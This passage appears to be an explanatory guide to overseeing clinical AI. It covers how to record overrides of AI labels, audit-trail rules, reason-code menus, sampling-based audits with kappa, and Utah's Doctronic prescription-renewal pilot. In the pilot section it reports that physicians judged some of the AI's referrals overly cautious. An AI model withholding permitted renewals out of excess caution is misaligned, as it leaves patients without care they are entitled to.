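Duke Health's commentary *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four conditions for real oversight: time to assess an output, knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had 75 minutes for six cases, more than 12 minutes each, but faulty advice still affected them. The trial didn't compare them with doctors who had less time, so the time they had may still have helped.

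Spending two more minutes on each of Ashby's 10,000 monthly heart tracings would also add about 333 hours of work a month, roughly the workload of two full-time doctors. The hospital would get more from that time by spending it on the outputs that are most often wrong. In the Swedish data, 34% of the atrial flutter labels were wrong, compared with 7% of the atrial fibrillation labels. Flutter labels made up only 8% of the tracings but accounted for 30% of the errors.

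Skilled readers could also check the tracing just before the step that can cause harm. Lindow and colleagues suggest doing this at the specialist clinic that every Swedish patient already visits when starting blood thinners. Of the 12 patients who started the drugs by mistake, five later received the correct diagnosis, either at this clinic or during follow-up. This check would protect patients from unnecessary blood thinners, but it wouldn't help anyone whose fibrillation the software had missed, because they would never reach the clinic.

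## How to record an override

When a doctor corrects a diagnosis after treatment has begun, as happened to some of the Swedish patients, the people who have already relied on the original diagnosis need to know about the change. Months later, someone may also have to work out whether the software, a doctor or a badly placed electrode caused the error, and they can do that only if the hospital recorded the right details at the time.

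### What the record should hold

Suppose Ashby General's software labels a woman's heart tracing as atrial fibrillation, and the label goes straight into her record. A ward doctor reads it and starts a blood thinner. That afternoon, a cardiologist sees that the rhythm is normal apart from frequent early beats, and she corrects the label. Here is a complete entry for this after-the-fact correction, with the question that each field helps someone answer later:

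| Field | Entry | Later question |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and test | Patient 40718; tracing E-22915, recorded 14 April, 09:12 | Whose result changed? |
| Original output | "Atrial fibrillation", released 09:13 | What did staff see before the correction? |
| System version | ECG reader 4.2, settings of 2 March | Did the error begin with an update? |
| Inputs as they stood | Stored copy of the tracing; age 71; female; no earlier tracing supplied | Would the same data produce the same output again? |
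| Replacement | "Normal rhythm with frequent early beats" | What should staff rely on now? |
| Author of the change | Dr Helen Pryce, cardiologist, own login | Did she have the authority and the skill? |
| Time of the change | 14 April, 14:31 | How long was the wrong label in use? |
| Reason | Output wrong: early beats read as fibrillation | Is the same fault affecting other patients? |
| Evidence | Normal small wave before each ordinary beat; repeat tracing at 14:20 agrees | Was the override justified? |
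| Actions already taken | Dr Tom Addis prescribed apixaban, a blood thinner, at 09:52; nurse gave one dose at 10:30 | Which treatment needs review? |
| People informed | Dr Addis by phone at 14:35 (he stopped the drug); patient at 15:10 | Did the correction reach everyone who relied on the original? |
| Other copies | Diagnosis removed from the problem list at 14:45 | Could the wrong label still resurface? |

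The software can automatically fill in the first four fields, as well as the author and the time. It should store a copy of the inputs rather than a link, because the linked data may change later, for example when someone corrects a weight or an age. The settings need their own date, because a hospital can change a threshold without installing a new software version.

The field for actions already taken is the hardest to complete. A computer can list everyone who opened the tracing and every order that followed, but it can't list who heard the diagnosis on a ward round, so Dr Pryce has to ask. When a radiologist dismisses a bleeding flag before anyone else has seen it, the last three fields are usually empty and the entry takes much less work.

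### Adding to the record instead of overwriting it

A correction should create a new version and leave the old one readable. If Dr Pryce's label had replaced the software's, the record would show a normal rhythm and an unexplained dose of a blood thinner, and a later reader might conclude that Dr Addis had prescribed it carelessly. The correction may also be wrong. In an ordinary month, Ashby's doctors override 490 labels, 190 of which were right. Nobody can restore those 190 without the originals.

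Overwriting also prevents anyone from measuring the software's accuracy. Someone who had only the month's final labels would think Ashby's software was 95.8% accurate, when it was 95%, and couldn't tell how many errors the doctors had fixed or made.

If a record keeps both the system's original output and the correction, a busy nurse may act on the wrong one. The record should therefore open on the corrected version and label it as a correction. The original can be one click away, marked as withdrawn.

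### US rules on corrected reports and audit trails

American laboratories already have to work this way. eCFR's *Part 493—Laboratory Requirements* (2026), from the online edition of federal regulations, requires a laboratory that finds an error in a reported result to promptly notify whoever ordered the test and anyone else responsible for using the result. The laboratory must also issue a corrected report and keep copies of both reports. Under federal guidance, it must clearly label the new report as corrected. Beaumont Hospitals' *Notification of Corrected Laboratory Results* (2020), an American hospital group's procedure, makes laboratory staff responsible for all of this, including telephoning the correction.

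The rule (42 CFR 493.1291) covers only laboratory tests on material from the human body that are more complex than the simple "waived" kind. It would apply to a wrong potassium result from an American hospital's main laboratory, but not to a heart tracing or a head scan, because neither involves a sample. The rule also bars a laboratory that sends a sample elsewhere from revising the other laboratory's result, so if it suspects an error, it has to contact the laboratory that did the test.

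The other rule people often cite is 21 CFR Part 11, which sets conditions for electronic records that FDA regulations require or that companies submit to the agency. It mainly affects makers of drugs and medical devices and does not cover ordinary patient records. If an American hospital complained to the maker of its ECG software about a wrong label, Part 11 would govern the maker's complaint file but not the hospital's own entry. Under the HIPAA security rule, hospitals have a looser duty to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient information.

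eCFR's *Part 11—Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2026) is still a useful model. It requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail showing when people create, modify or delete records. It adds that "Record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information", and companies must keep the trail at least as long as the record. Gabriel Buta, in a blog post for the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, complains that many companies think it is enough to log who changed what and when, and neglect the requirements that the trail be secure and that earlier information stay visible. But even a company that meets all these requirements may not know why somebody made a change, because the audit-trail clause doesn't require a reason or evidence.

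### FHIR's Provenance and AuditEvent records

Hospitals often need to send a correction to another organisation's computer. Many use FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard format for exchanging health data. It has two kinds of record for a change. A Provenance record describes where a piece of information came from, and an AuditEvent logs something that happened in a computer system, including somebody merely opening a file. For the woman's tracing, they would work together like this:

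1. Ashby's system stores the software's label as version 1 of a diagnostic report. A Provenance record names the software as the author and links to its version number.
2. Dr Pryce's correction creates version 2, with the status "corrected".
3. A second Provenance record points to version 2, names Dr Pryce, gives the time and identifies version 1 as the source she revised.
4. AuditEvents log her change at 14:31 and, earlier in the day, each person who opened version 1.

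The AuditEvents give Dr Pryce a list of people to call, although opening a report doesn't prove that someone acted on it.

FHIR doesn't require servers to keep old versions, so the link to version 1 may not work. In release 4, which many systems use, Provenance has a field for the reason, but the standard codes describe broad purposes such as treatment or payment, so the clinical reason has to go in as text or in the report itself. Before relying on this, a hospital could correct a dummy patient's report and then try to retrieve the original.

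### Certification and the EU AI Act

In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health-record software. Under its decision-support criterion, introduced for 2025, certified software must let clinicians give feedback on advice based on explicit evidence, such as a guideline. Designated users must be able to export a computer-readable record of the advice, the action taken, any comment, the user, the date and the location. These requirements do not cover the predictions of machine-learning models. They apply only to the developer, so clinicians can leave the feedback box empty.

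That criterion is changing under ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule that cuts back the certification programme and takes effect on 28 December 2026. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), the revised criterion drops the requirements on source attributes (details of how a tool was built and tested) and on managing the risks of predictive tools. Neither requirement concerns clinicians' feedback, but a hospital should check the revised text before relying on the export, and write the export into its contract with the developer anyway. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* confirms that the privacy and security criteria, which include tamper-resistant audit logs, remain in force.

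The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically. Hospitals using these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Like the Act's oversight rules, these duties have been postponed to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. Guidance from before the postponement, including that of Dennstädt and colleagues, gives the earlier date of August 2026.

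Complying with the Act may not produce a usable override record. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces, the Act requires the log to name whoever verified the results. It sets no such requirement for medical systems, so their logs could contain every output and no overrides. Keeping logs for six months is also not long enough for some errors to surface. In the London breast-screening study, some of the cancers that arbitrators had dismissed were found only at the next screening, three years later. A hospital should keep its override records for at least as long as the relevant errors usually take to appear.

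### Reason codes in two Saudi hospitals

At two hospitals in Riyadh, physicians who overrode a drug alert had to pick an option from a menu. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4,231,743 overrides between June 2015 and December 2017, or 95.2% of all alerts. About four in five of these overrides have no usable explanation, because the physician chose either "No Overridden Reason Selected" (37.7%) or "Physician Approved Override" (43.4%), which only restates that the alert was overridden.

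The menu caused much of the problem. Its other options included "Physician Clinical Judgement" and "Physician Addressed", and none of them let a doctor record a fact about the patient or a fault in the alert. A doctor whose patient had safely taken the same two drugs for years could record that only by typing it in.

Physicians typed something in 13,461 cases, and 9,158 of those entries (68%) were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". These entries make up only 0.2% of all overrides, but they show how people respond to a text box they see too often. Inpatient prescribing set off more than three alerts for every drug ordered, and four in five of the hospitals' alerts warned of duplicate drugs. A doctor who made up a 9 mg dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths could trigger several of these alerts and have nothing worth explaining about any of them.

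Overrides can be appropriate even when they are poorly documented. Two clinical pharmacists checked 307 of them against the patients' records and judged 244 (79%) appropriate. The sample contained similar numbers of most alert types, so 79% isn't an estimate for all 4.2 million. The result for one type of allergy alert is worrying, because only 16 of 37 overrides were appropriate and reviewers could not have found the inappropriate ones from the codes.

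### Comments on a kidney-disease alert

Override reasons were much more informative in an American trial. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure at 15 primary care clinics. When the doctor opened the patient's chart, the alert recommended starting a drug or changing its dose. To continue, the doctor had to accept the alert, defer it or override it with a reason.

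Doctors overrode 742 of the 1,243 alerts. Most of the options on this menu described what the doctor would do next:

| Reason | Overrides |
|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 |
| Will review chart | 188 |
| Will discuss with patient | 179 |
| Will order different dose | 11 |
| Other | 81 |

A reviewer can check a reason like "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" against the chart, which nobody can do with "clinical judgement".

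Doctors also typed 98 comments. Some gave medical facts, such as "angioedema to ACE!", meaning the patient had had a dangerous swelling from ACE inhibitors. Others described problems with the alert that the menu had no option for. "Not PCP" came from someone who wasn't the patient's primary care physician, so the alert had reached the wrong person. Another doctor wrote "Never met him yet. This field is too early". Samal and colleagues concluded that interrupting doctors as they opened the chart was a major design flaw, although it was the only consistent point in the doctors' work that still left time to prescribe.

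Doctors did not have to give a reason if they deferred the alert. They deferred it 182 times, and in 18 of those cases they deferred it again at a later visit. They may have been short of time, or found deferral the quickest way to dismiss the alert. Four doctors also appear to have signed an order by mistake. One of their patients found losartan, a blood-pressure drug, on her medication list and wrote to say that she had never taken it. Samal and colleagues cite earlier research that links such errors to alerts that block the screen until the user responds.

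Some doctors in this log overrode the alert without rejecting its advice, leaving the comment "done" or "already discussed". Across the whole trial, doctors who saw the alerts ordered the recommended care more often than those who didn't (49.9% against 34.6%), even though they signed only about a third of the orders they started inside the alert. Some of them probably closed the alert and placed the order from their usual screen. A hospital that counts clicks on an alert should also check what the doctor ordered in the following minutes.

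### How much explanation to ask for

At the Riyadh hospitals, the number of alerts matters at least as much as the quality of the menu. Spending ten seconds to explain each override properly would have taken staff there about 380 hours a month, which is more than two doctors work full-time. Ashby's doctors override 490 heart-tracing labels a month, and recording a reason and a line of evidence takes them 30 seconds each time, or about four hours a month. A written reason takes little time when overrides are rare and matter to the patient, but a hospital whose staff dismiss thousands of alerts a day should first remove the useless ones.

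Besides taking time, asking for reasons makes disagreeing with the software even more work. A short menu limits the extra work. Each option should state something that a reviewer can check: the input was wrong, the software misinterpreted correct data, the output was right but the patient declined, the output was right but the benefit outweighed the risk, or the alert reached the wrong person or came at the wrong time. The menu should also include "unsure", so that nobody has to invent a reason, and an optional comment box, since comments in the kidney trial contained information that its menu couldn't capture. Staff who look for software faults can read the comments in bulk.

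A compulsory sentence is worth the trouble where a wrong override could kill someone, as well as where public money is at stake.

### Changes that escape the log

Even a well-designed override log does not capture changes that people make by other routes, most obviously by editing an input, such as a patient's weight, to clear a dose alert. The system can catch these edits by recording with each new output which data changed since the last one and who changed them. Reviewers could then look at cases where an edit cleared an alert within a minute or two.

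Shared accounts put the wrong name on an entry. On a busy ward, one nurse may log in at seven and four colleagues may use her session until lunch. Part 11 requires each electronic signature to belong to one person and forbids reassigning it. A hospital could adopt the same rule, but people share sessions because logging in is slow. The rule will probably fail unless the hospital also provides a faster way to log in, such as a badge reader.

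Many corrections happen in conversation. For example, a cardiologist on a ward round says that an ECG the system labeled as atrial fibrillation doesn't show it. The ward doctor cancels the blood thinner, but the label stays in the record, where the next doctor will find it. Whoever acts on a spoken correction should record it and name the person who made it, so that person can confirm it later.

Vendors can change a system without anyone at the hospital touching it, particularly if it runs on the vendor's own servers. If a vendor raises the threshold for a bleeding flag, radiologists dismiss fewer flags, and it looks from the log as if they trust the software more than before. Contracts should require notice and a new version number for every change, including changes to thresholds. The hospital can also check for changes by running the same few hundred old scans through the software every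 month and comparing the outputs.

When AI drafts a note, the only practical way to record an override is to store the draft with the signed version. Counting the errors that doctors removed, as researchers did in the emergency-department trial, requires both texts. Comparing them can't show whether the doctor read the sentences she left unchanged. Storing drafts also means keeping statements about patients that a doctor has rejected as untrue.

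### Whether a rejected finding should stay in the patient's record

People disagree about whether to leave an AI finding in the chart once a clinician has rejected it. The argument for leaving it is that the clinician may be wrong. Ashby's radiologists dismiss 60 bleeding flags each month, and about five of those dismissals are wrong. If one of those five patients comes back two days later with a worse headache, the next doctor would want to know about the flag.

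But the other 55 flags were false. A doctor who finds "possible bleed" in an old chart may order another scan or withhold a blood thinner that the patient needs. Staff also copy wrong labels from one note to the next, and anyone who sees the old flag before reading the scan no longer gives an independent opinion. Some radiologists may worry that a stored flag will be used against them in court, and recall patients unnecessarily to protect themselves. Deleting rejected flags would remove that worry, but it would also destroy the evidence that most of the dismissals were right.

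The hospital can avoid much of this conflict by storing the finding somewhere other than the list of diagnoses. It can keep every rejected output in a log linked to the scan, open to auditors and the patient's doctors, and to the patient on request. An output that someone received or acted on before the correction belongs in the chart, marked as withdrawn, because later readers need it to understand the treatment that followed. If the radiologist rejected a flag only after some thought, she can give the next doctor both the finding and her reason for dismissing it by adding a line to her report: "Software flagged a bright spot on the left; I judge it to be calcium."

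## How to audit overrides case by case

A log lists which outputs clinicians changed, but auditors have to check the patients' records to find out whether the changes were right. They draw a sample of cases and judge each one against criteria they wrote beforehand.

### Defining an override and writing the criteria

The auditors first need a rule for what counts as one override. At Ashby, a doctor who changes "atrial fibrillation" to "normal rhythm" has overridden the software, but one who only adds the heart rate hasn't. A prescriber who closes the same warning three times while writing one order has made one decision, which should count as one override. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) dropped five duplicates from its sample of overridden alerts, along with four cases in which somebody later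 cancelled the drug.

For each case, reviewers should judge whether the output was right and, separately, whether the override was justified given what the clinician could have known. An override can be justified even when the output was right, as with the patient who refused a correctly recommended blood thinner. A radiologist who dismisses every flag from scanner 3 without opening the scan will be right about two times in three, but reviewers should not count those dismissals as justified.

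If reviewers see the cases before they write the criteria, they may fit the criteria to what their colleagues did. The criteria should be specific enough that two strangers would apply them the same way. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, turned prescribers' reasons for overriding drug-interaction alerts into criteria a reviewer can check. "Will monitor as recommended" counted only if the prescriber ordered the right test in time, for example an INR within three weeks or a methotrexate test within three days. "Patient has already tolerated combination" counted only if five half-lives of the newer drug had passed. A half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of a drug, and after about five, a drug taken regularly has reached its full level in the blood.

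Audit criteria usually need a trial run. In the study by Cho and colleagues, six physicians, pharmacists and nurses wrote the criteria, tried them on 50 randomly chosen overrides, and revised them until they agreed on more than 90%. Auditors should keep trial cases out of the final sample because the reviewers have already discussed them.

### Hiding names, outputs and outcomes

A reviewer who knows that a respected cardiologist made an override may judge it less strictly. Removing the name helps, although in a small department people recognise each other's phrasing. Cho and colleagues partially blinded their reviewers, who knew that some cases might come from frequent overriders but not how often any individual prescriber overrode.

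Hiding the system's answer takes more planning. A reviewer can label a heart tracing before she sees the software's label or the doctor's. But if every tracing in her pile comes from an override, she already knows somebody disagreed with the software, so the pile should also include tracings whose software labels the doctors accepted. With drug alerts, the reviewer has to see the alert, because she is judging the decision to dismiss it.

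Reviewers should also judge the decision before they learn how the patient fared. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to rate the care in cases where a patient had been injured. Some read a version with a temporary injury, and others read the same case with a permanent one. The share of "appropriate" ratings was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. The outcome can still help establish whether the system's output was right, so auditors should reveal it after the reviewers have recorded their verdict on the decision.

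### Two reviewers and the kappa statistic

Two people should judge each case without conferring. If that is too much work, the second can judge a random subset, which at least shows how much the verdicts depend on the reviewer.

Here is how two reviewers at Ashby might judge whether the software's label was wrong in 100 overridden heart tracings:

| | B: label wrong | B: label right |
|---|---|---|
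| A: label wrong | 54 | 7 |
| A: label right | 7 | 32 |

They agree on 86 of the 100. But some of this agreement would occur even if both were guessing. Each reviewer calls 61% of the labels wrong, so two people guessing at that rate would both say "wrong" in 37.2% of cases (0.61 × 0.61) and both say "right" in 15.2% (0.39 × 0.39), and would therefore agree 52.4% of the time. The kappa statistic, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

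κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.86 − 0.524) / (1 − 0.524) = 0.71.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers often call a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch, who proposed these labels in 1977, admitted that the cut-offs were arbitrary.

Kappa can be low when errors are rare, even if reviewers agree on nearly every case. Suppose the same reviewers read 300 tracings whose labels the doctors had accepted. Both reviewers think four labels are wrong, each suspects three others that the other reviewer accepts, and both accept the remaining 290. They agree on 98% of the tracings, but kappa is only 0.56, because two people who say "wrong" this rarely would agree about 95% of the time by chance. The low kappa reflects a real problem, since they agreed on only four of the ten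 labels that either of them suspected. Auditors should publish the table of verdicts along with kappa.

A third reviewer can settle the disputes. The auditors should calculate kappa from the first verdicts, before any discussion, because later verdicts may reflect compromise. If one kind of tracing causes most of the disputes, its criterion is probably too vague, and the auditors should rewrite it and review again the cases they judged under the old wording.

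### Audits of drug alerts

Slight and colleagues audited drug-interaction alerts at 36 American primary care practices from 2009 to 2011. The alerts warned of combinations likely to cause serious injury, and the practices had already removed many of the less useful alerts. Prescribers overrode 14,966 of the 24,849 alerts, or 60.2%. The researchers picked the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, drew eight overrides at random from each, and judged 158 of the 496 (32%) inappropriate. The combination risked a sharp fall in blood pressure in 45 of the 158, and serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal reaction to too much serotonin, in 34.

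Those 158 patients were at risk, but the figure doesn't show how many were harmed. It also can't be used as an estimate for all 14,966 overrides, because the sample came only from the people who overrode the most.

The researchers then read the charts for the other 338 overrides to check whether prescribers had done what they said they would. Of the 121 who had said they would monitor the patient, only 43 did. Overall, prescribers had followed through in 214 of the 338 cases, so 43% of the 496 overrides were both acceptable on paper and properly carried out. An audit of the stated reasons alone would have reported 68% as acceptable. The charts also contained a possible reason for 70 of the 80 overrides where the prescriber had chosen "other" and typed nothing. The study's kappa of 0.84 comes from this stage, in which a second reviewer checked 80 charts, and doesn't cover the 158 overrides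 judged inappropriate.

Cho and colleagues studied alerts about drugs that need care in patients with poor kidney function, in the same practices and over the same three years. Prescribers overrode 3,221 of the 4,120 alerts. The researchers sampled 300 overrides, 200 from the 25 prescribers who overrode most often and 100 from others who had also received more than 20 alerts. They could use 289, and judged only 85 (29.4%) appropriate. Many of the appropriate overrides involved a patient whose kidney function had dipped briefly below the alert's threshold or was close to it. The reviewers' kappa was 0.93.

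The frequent overriders dismissed 95% of their alerts and the comparison group 79%, but reviewers judged similar shares of their overrides appropriate (28.4% and 31.6%). A manager who retrained only the frequent overriders would have missed colleagues whose overrides were inappropriate about as often. The difference between kinds of prescription was much larger, with reviewers accepting about 36% of overrides on renewals and 5% on new prescriptions. The sample excluded prescribers with 20 or fewer alerts, who received about half of all the kidney alerts, and their overrides may have been better or worse.

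The systematic review by Poly and colleagues shows how much these results vary:

| Alert type | Appropriate overrides, lowest to highest study |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63.4% to 100% |
| Dose | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Kidney function | 27% to 87.5% |
| Older patients | 14.3% to 57% |
| Drug interaction | 0% to 95% |

In the studies that reported kappa, it ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, so reviewers within a study usually agreed with each other, but results varied widely between studies. Differences between hospitals and alerts may not be the main reason. One study in the review, by Nanji and colleagues, covered outpatients from 2009 to 2011, as Slight's study did, and both found that prescribers overrode 60.2% of interaction alerts. Nanji worked on both studies, and they probably drew on the same alerts. Yet Nanji's reviewers judged 12% of the interaction overrides appropriate, against 68% in Slight's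 study. If the alerts were the same, the gap must come from the sampling or the criteria. It doesn't show in the kappas, which were 0.89 and 0.84. An audit report should print its criteria in full, because reviewers can agree almost perfectly under criteria that other experts would reject.

Five of the 23 studies also looked for injuries from drugs, and according to Poly and colleagues, all five found more of them after inappropriate overrides. This suggests the reviewers were detecting real danger. But the studies were observational, and three of the five took place in intensive care, where a patient who needs a risky drug combination may already be sicker than one who doesn't.

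### From drug alerts to AI diagnoses

The methods of these audits apply to AI diagnosis better than their results do. A drug alert usually follows a written rule, so a reviewer can look it up and check whether it applied. Most AI labels for heart tracings have no such rule behind them, so the reviewer has to work out the rhythm herself. Prescribers also override most drug alerts, while Ashby's doctors override about one heart-tracing label in 20. Ashby therefore can't use a finding that 30% or 70% of alert overrides were appropriate to estimate how many of its doctors' overrides are.

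Doctors who reject an AI's diagnosis probably also fail to follow through on some of their plans. A doctor who plans to repeat the test, for example, can forget to do so, just as the prescribers forgot to monitor their patients. Auditors should check the chart for the repeat test.

Audits of AI can also cover errors that audits of drug alerts miss. When alert software fails to warn about a dangerous drug combination, there is no override for auditors to sample. AI that labels every tracing produces an output for each patient, so auditors can reread tracings whose labels nobody questioned.

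The London breast-screening study of 2026 comes close to a full audit of overridden AI outputs, because its long follow-up let the researchers count the cancers among the recalls that arbitrators had overruled. But the arbitrators judged old images, and might have decided differently if a patient's care had depended on their decisions.

### Why auditing overrides alone fails

Ashby's doctors override 490 of the month's 10,000 heart-tracing labels. Of these overrides, 300 correct an error and 190 replace a label that was right. Another 200 wrong labels pass unnoticed. Because the override rate (4.9%) is close to the software's error rate (5%), a manager who compared only the two rates could easily conclude that the doctors catch nearly every error.

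Very different months can produce the same 490 overrides:

| | Wrong labels | Wrong labels overridden | False overrides | Wrong labels missed | Overrides where the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby's usual month | 500 | 300 | 190 | 200 | 61% |
| Nearly perfect doctors | 500 | 490 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| Doctors who override at random | 500 | 25 | 465 | 475 | 5% |
| Software that has got worse | 1,000 | 300 | 190 | 700 | 61% |

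Auditing only the overrides would distinguish Ashby's usual doctors from perfect ones and from ones who override at random. But the result would be the same if the software's error rate had doubled and the doctors had missed all the extra errors. The physicians in the heart-sound trial mostly failed to notice when their AI deteriorated, so a hospital can't rely on its doctors to catch a rise in errors.

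### Sampling the accepted outputs

To estimate how many errors the doctors miss, the auditors have to recheck labels that the doctors accepted. Ashby's auditors take a random 100 of the 490 overrides and a random 300 of the 9,510 accepted labels. After settling their disagreements, the reviewers conclude that the software was wrong in 61 of the 100 overrides and 6 of the 300 accepted labels.

The auditors then scale each sample up to its own total:

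- overrides: 61/100 × 490 ≈ 299 wrong labels;
- accepted labels: 6/300 × 9,510 ≈ 190 wrong labels.

Together these give about 489 errors, close to the true 500. Simply pooling the samples would overstate the software's error rate at 17% (67 errors in 400 tracings), because overrides make up a quarter of the sample but only a twentieth of the outputs.

The estimate of missed errors is very uncertain because it is based on only six errors in a sample of 300. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0.7% to 4.3%, or about 70 to 410 missed errors a month. Ashby's doctors might therefore be catching anywhere from 42% to 81% of the software's errors. Even if the reviewers had found no errors in the 300, there could still have been up to about 115 among the 9,510.

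Rereading 1,200 accepted labels and finding 25 errors would narrow the range to roughly 130 to 290. If two reviewers each spend two minutes on a tracing, this takes 80 hours of reviewer time instead of 20. Ashby could spread the work over four months, although a fault that began in the last month would then be harder to see. Auditors who mainly want examples to learn from can draw extra cases from the kinds of output that are most often wrong, as long as they estimate the errors in each kind separately by multiplying its error rate in the sample by the total number of accepted labels of that kind.

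Some of the six patients may be taking a drug they don't need. The auditors should keep a key that links the anonymous cases to the patients, so that someone can contact their doctors straight away.

### Patients with no follow-up

Rereading a tracing is usually enough to determine the rhythm, but other outputs are harder to check without knowing what happened to the patient. Ashby's radiologists dismiss 60 bleeding flags a month, five of them wrongly. Suppose eight of the patients return with worse headaches and a second scan reveals three of the five bleeds, while the other 52 patients never come back.

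If the auditors count only the eight patients who had a second scan, they find the radiologists right in five cases, or 63%. This figure is far too low, because patients who are getting worse are more likely to return. If the auditors assume that the radiologists were right about everyone else, the figure rises to 95%. That is close to the true 92%, but it leaves out two of the five missed bleeds, perhaps because those patients went to another hospital or died at home.

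The auditors should record the 52 cases as "unknown" and investigate a random sample of them by calling the patients or having two radiologists reread the original scans without seeing the flag. They should also allow enough time for each kind of error to appear, which may be days for a bleed but years for a cancer.

Treatment can hide errors too. If software wrongly labels a healthy man's rhythm as atrial fibrillation and he starts a blood thinner, he will probably not have a stroke. An auditor who looks only at outcomes could mistake this for a success.

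### Override-rate thresholds

No single override rate is a good target for every system. A rate of 95% could be reasonable when almost all the alerts are useless, but disastrous when almost all are right. Cho and colleagues say the optimal rate for alerts is uncertain. If doctors were perfect, their override rate would equal the system's error rate, except where a patient's wishes or another good reason justified setting aside a correct output. They would override 5% of Ashby's heart-tracing labels now and 1% if an upgrade made the software 99% accurate. Perfect radiologists would dismiss 40% of the bleeding flags.

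A target also changes how doctors behave. If Ashby told its doctors to override no more than 3% of labels, a doctor near her limit could stay within it by accepting a label she doubts.

The rate is more useful as a sign that something has changed. Chance alone would move Ashby's monthly rate between about 4.5% and 5.3%. If it fell to 3%, the software might have improved, or the doctors might have stopped checking. A fresh audit sample would help show which.

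### Returning the findings to staff

Each doctor should see her own cases, including the wrong labels she accepted, along with the tracing and the reviewers' reasons. Otherwise, she may never learn which of her overrides were mistakes. She should also be able to reply to the reviewers, because she may know something that isn't in the chart.

The hospital shouldn't use such a small audit to rank people. If 20 doctors share the 100 sampled overrides, each has about five, and the difference between getting three and four right could easily be chance. Findings about the software should go to whoever maintains it, since many similar errors may have a single cause.

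### Reviewing autonomous decisions afterwards

When software acts without waiting for a person, an audit may be the only time a clinician looks at a decision. Utah is preparing for this with prescription renewals. Software from the company Doctronic questions patients who want to renew one of about 190 common drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

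| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The company must report agreement separately for the requests its AI accepts and those it denies, so that good results in one group don't hide poor results in the other. In October 2026, physicians still had to approve every recommendation, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The published figures therefore describe reviews done before a recommendation took effect.

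In the first five months of Doctronic's prescription refill pilot in Utah, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the referrals. They considered the remaining referrals overly cautious. When they didn't approve a renewal, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A disagreement therefore didn't necessarily mean that the renewal was dangerous.

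Together, these figures give 85% agreement. Treating the AI and the physicians as two reviewers gives a kappa of about 0.61, well below what the reviewers of drug alerts achieved. The true figure could be lower, because the physicians saw the AI's recommendation and may have leaned towards it.

The higher figure of 97% is the share of renewals that at least one of two physicians found appropriate. The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the figure. A fair test would send the second physician a random sample of both approved and unapproved renewals.

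The physicians also judged each renewal from information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about fainting, they might never learn that the patient had fainted. Auditors could check for such omissions by telephoning a sample of patients and taking their histories again. The sample of renewals was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, but the state has begun an independent review.

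Doctronic also graded its disagreements by medical risk. None that it reported in roughly the first three months rated above "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Other auditors should also grade disagreements by risk, because an agreement rate counts a missing routine blood test the same as a dangerous drug combination. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents by then, although physicians were still checking every renewal.

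Before the launch, Doctronic told regulators that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions, so the drop to 91% doesn't show that the software got worse. Regulators should therefore measure agreement on the task the software will perform.

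The first phase also includes only 250 patients for 190 drugs, or little more than one patient per drug, unless many patients renew several. The original list included apixaban, the blood thinner from Ashby's example, and flecainide, which can cause fatal heart rhythms in people with certain heart diseases. A good overall result would provide almost no evidence about either drug. Becker's describes the threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be a much stricter test than the agreement's. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires physicians to check them all.

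Sampling in the third phase could easily miss rare dangers. If the AI issued 2,000 renewals a month and 20 were dangerous, a 5% sample would miss all 20 more than a third of the time. A monthly check may also come after a patient has taken the drug for weeks. Reviewers should check a larger share of cases, and check them sooner, when a drug can do serious harm quickly.

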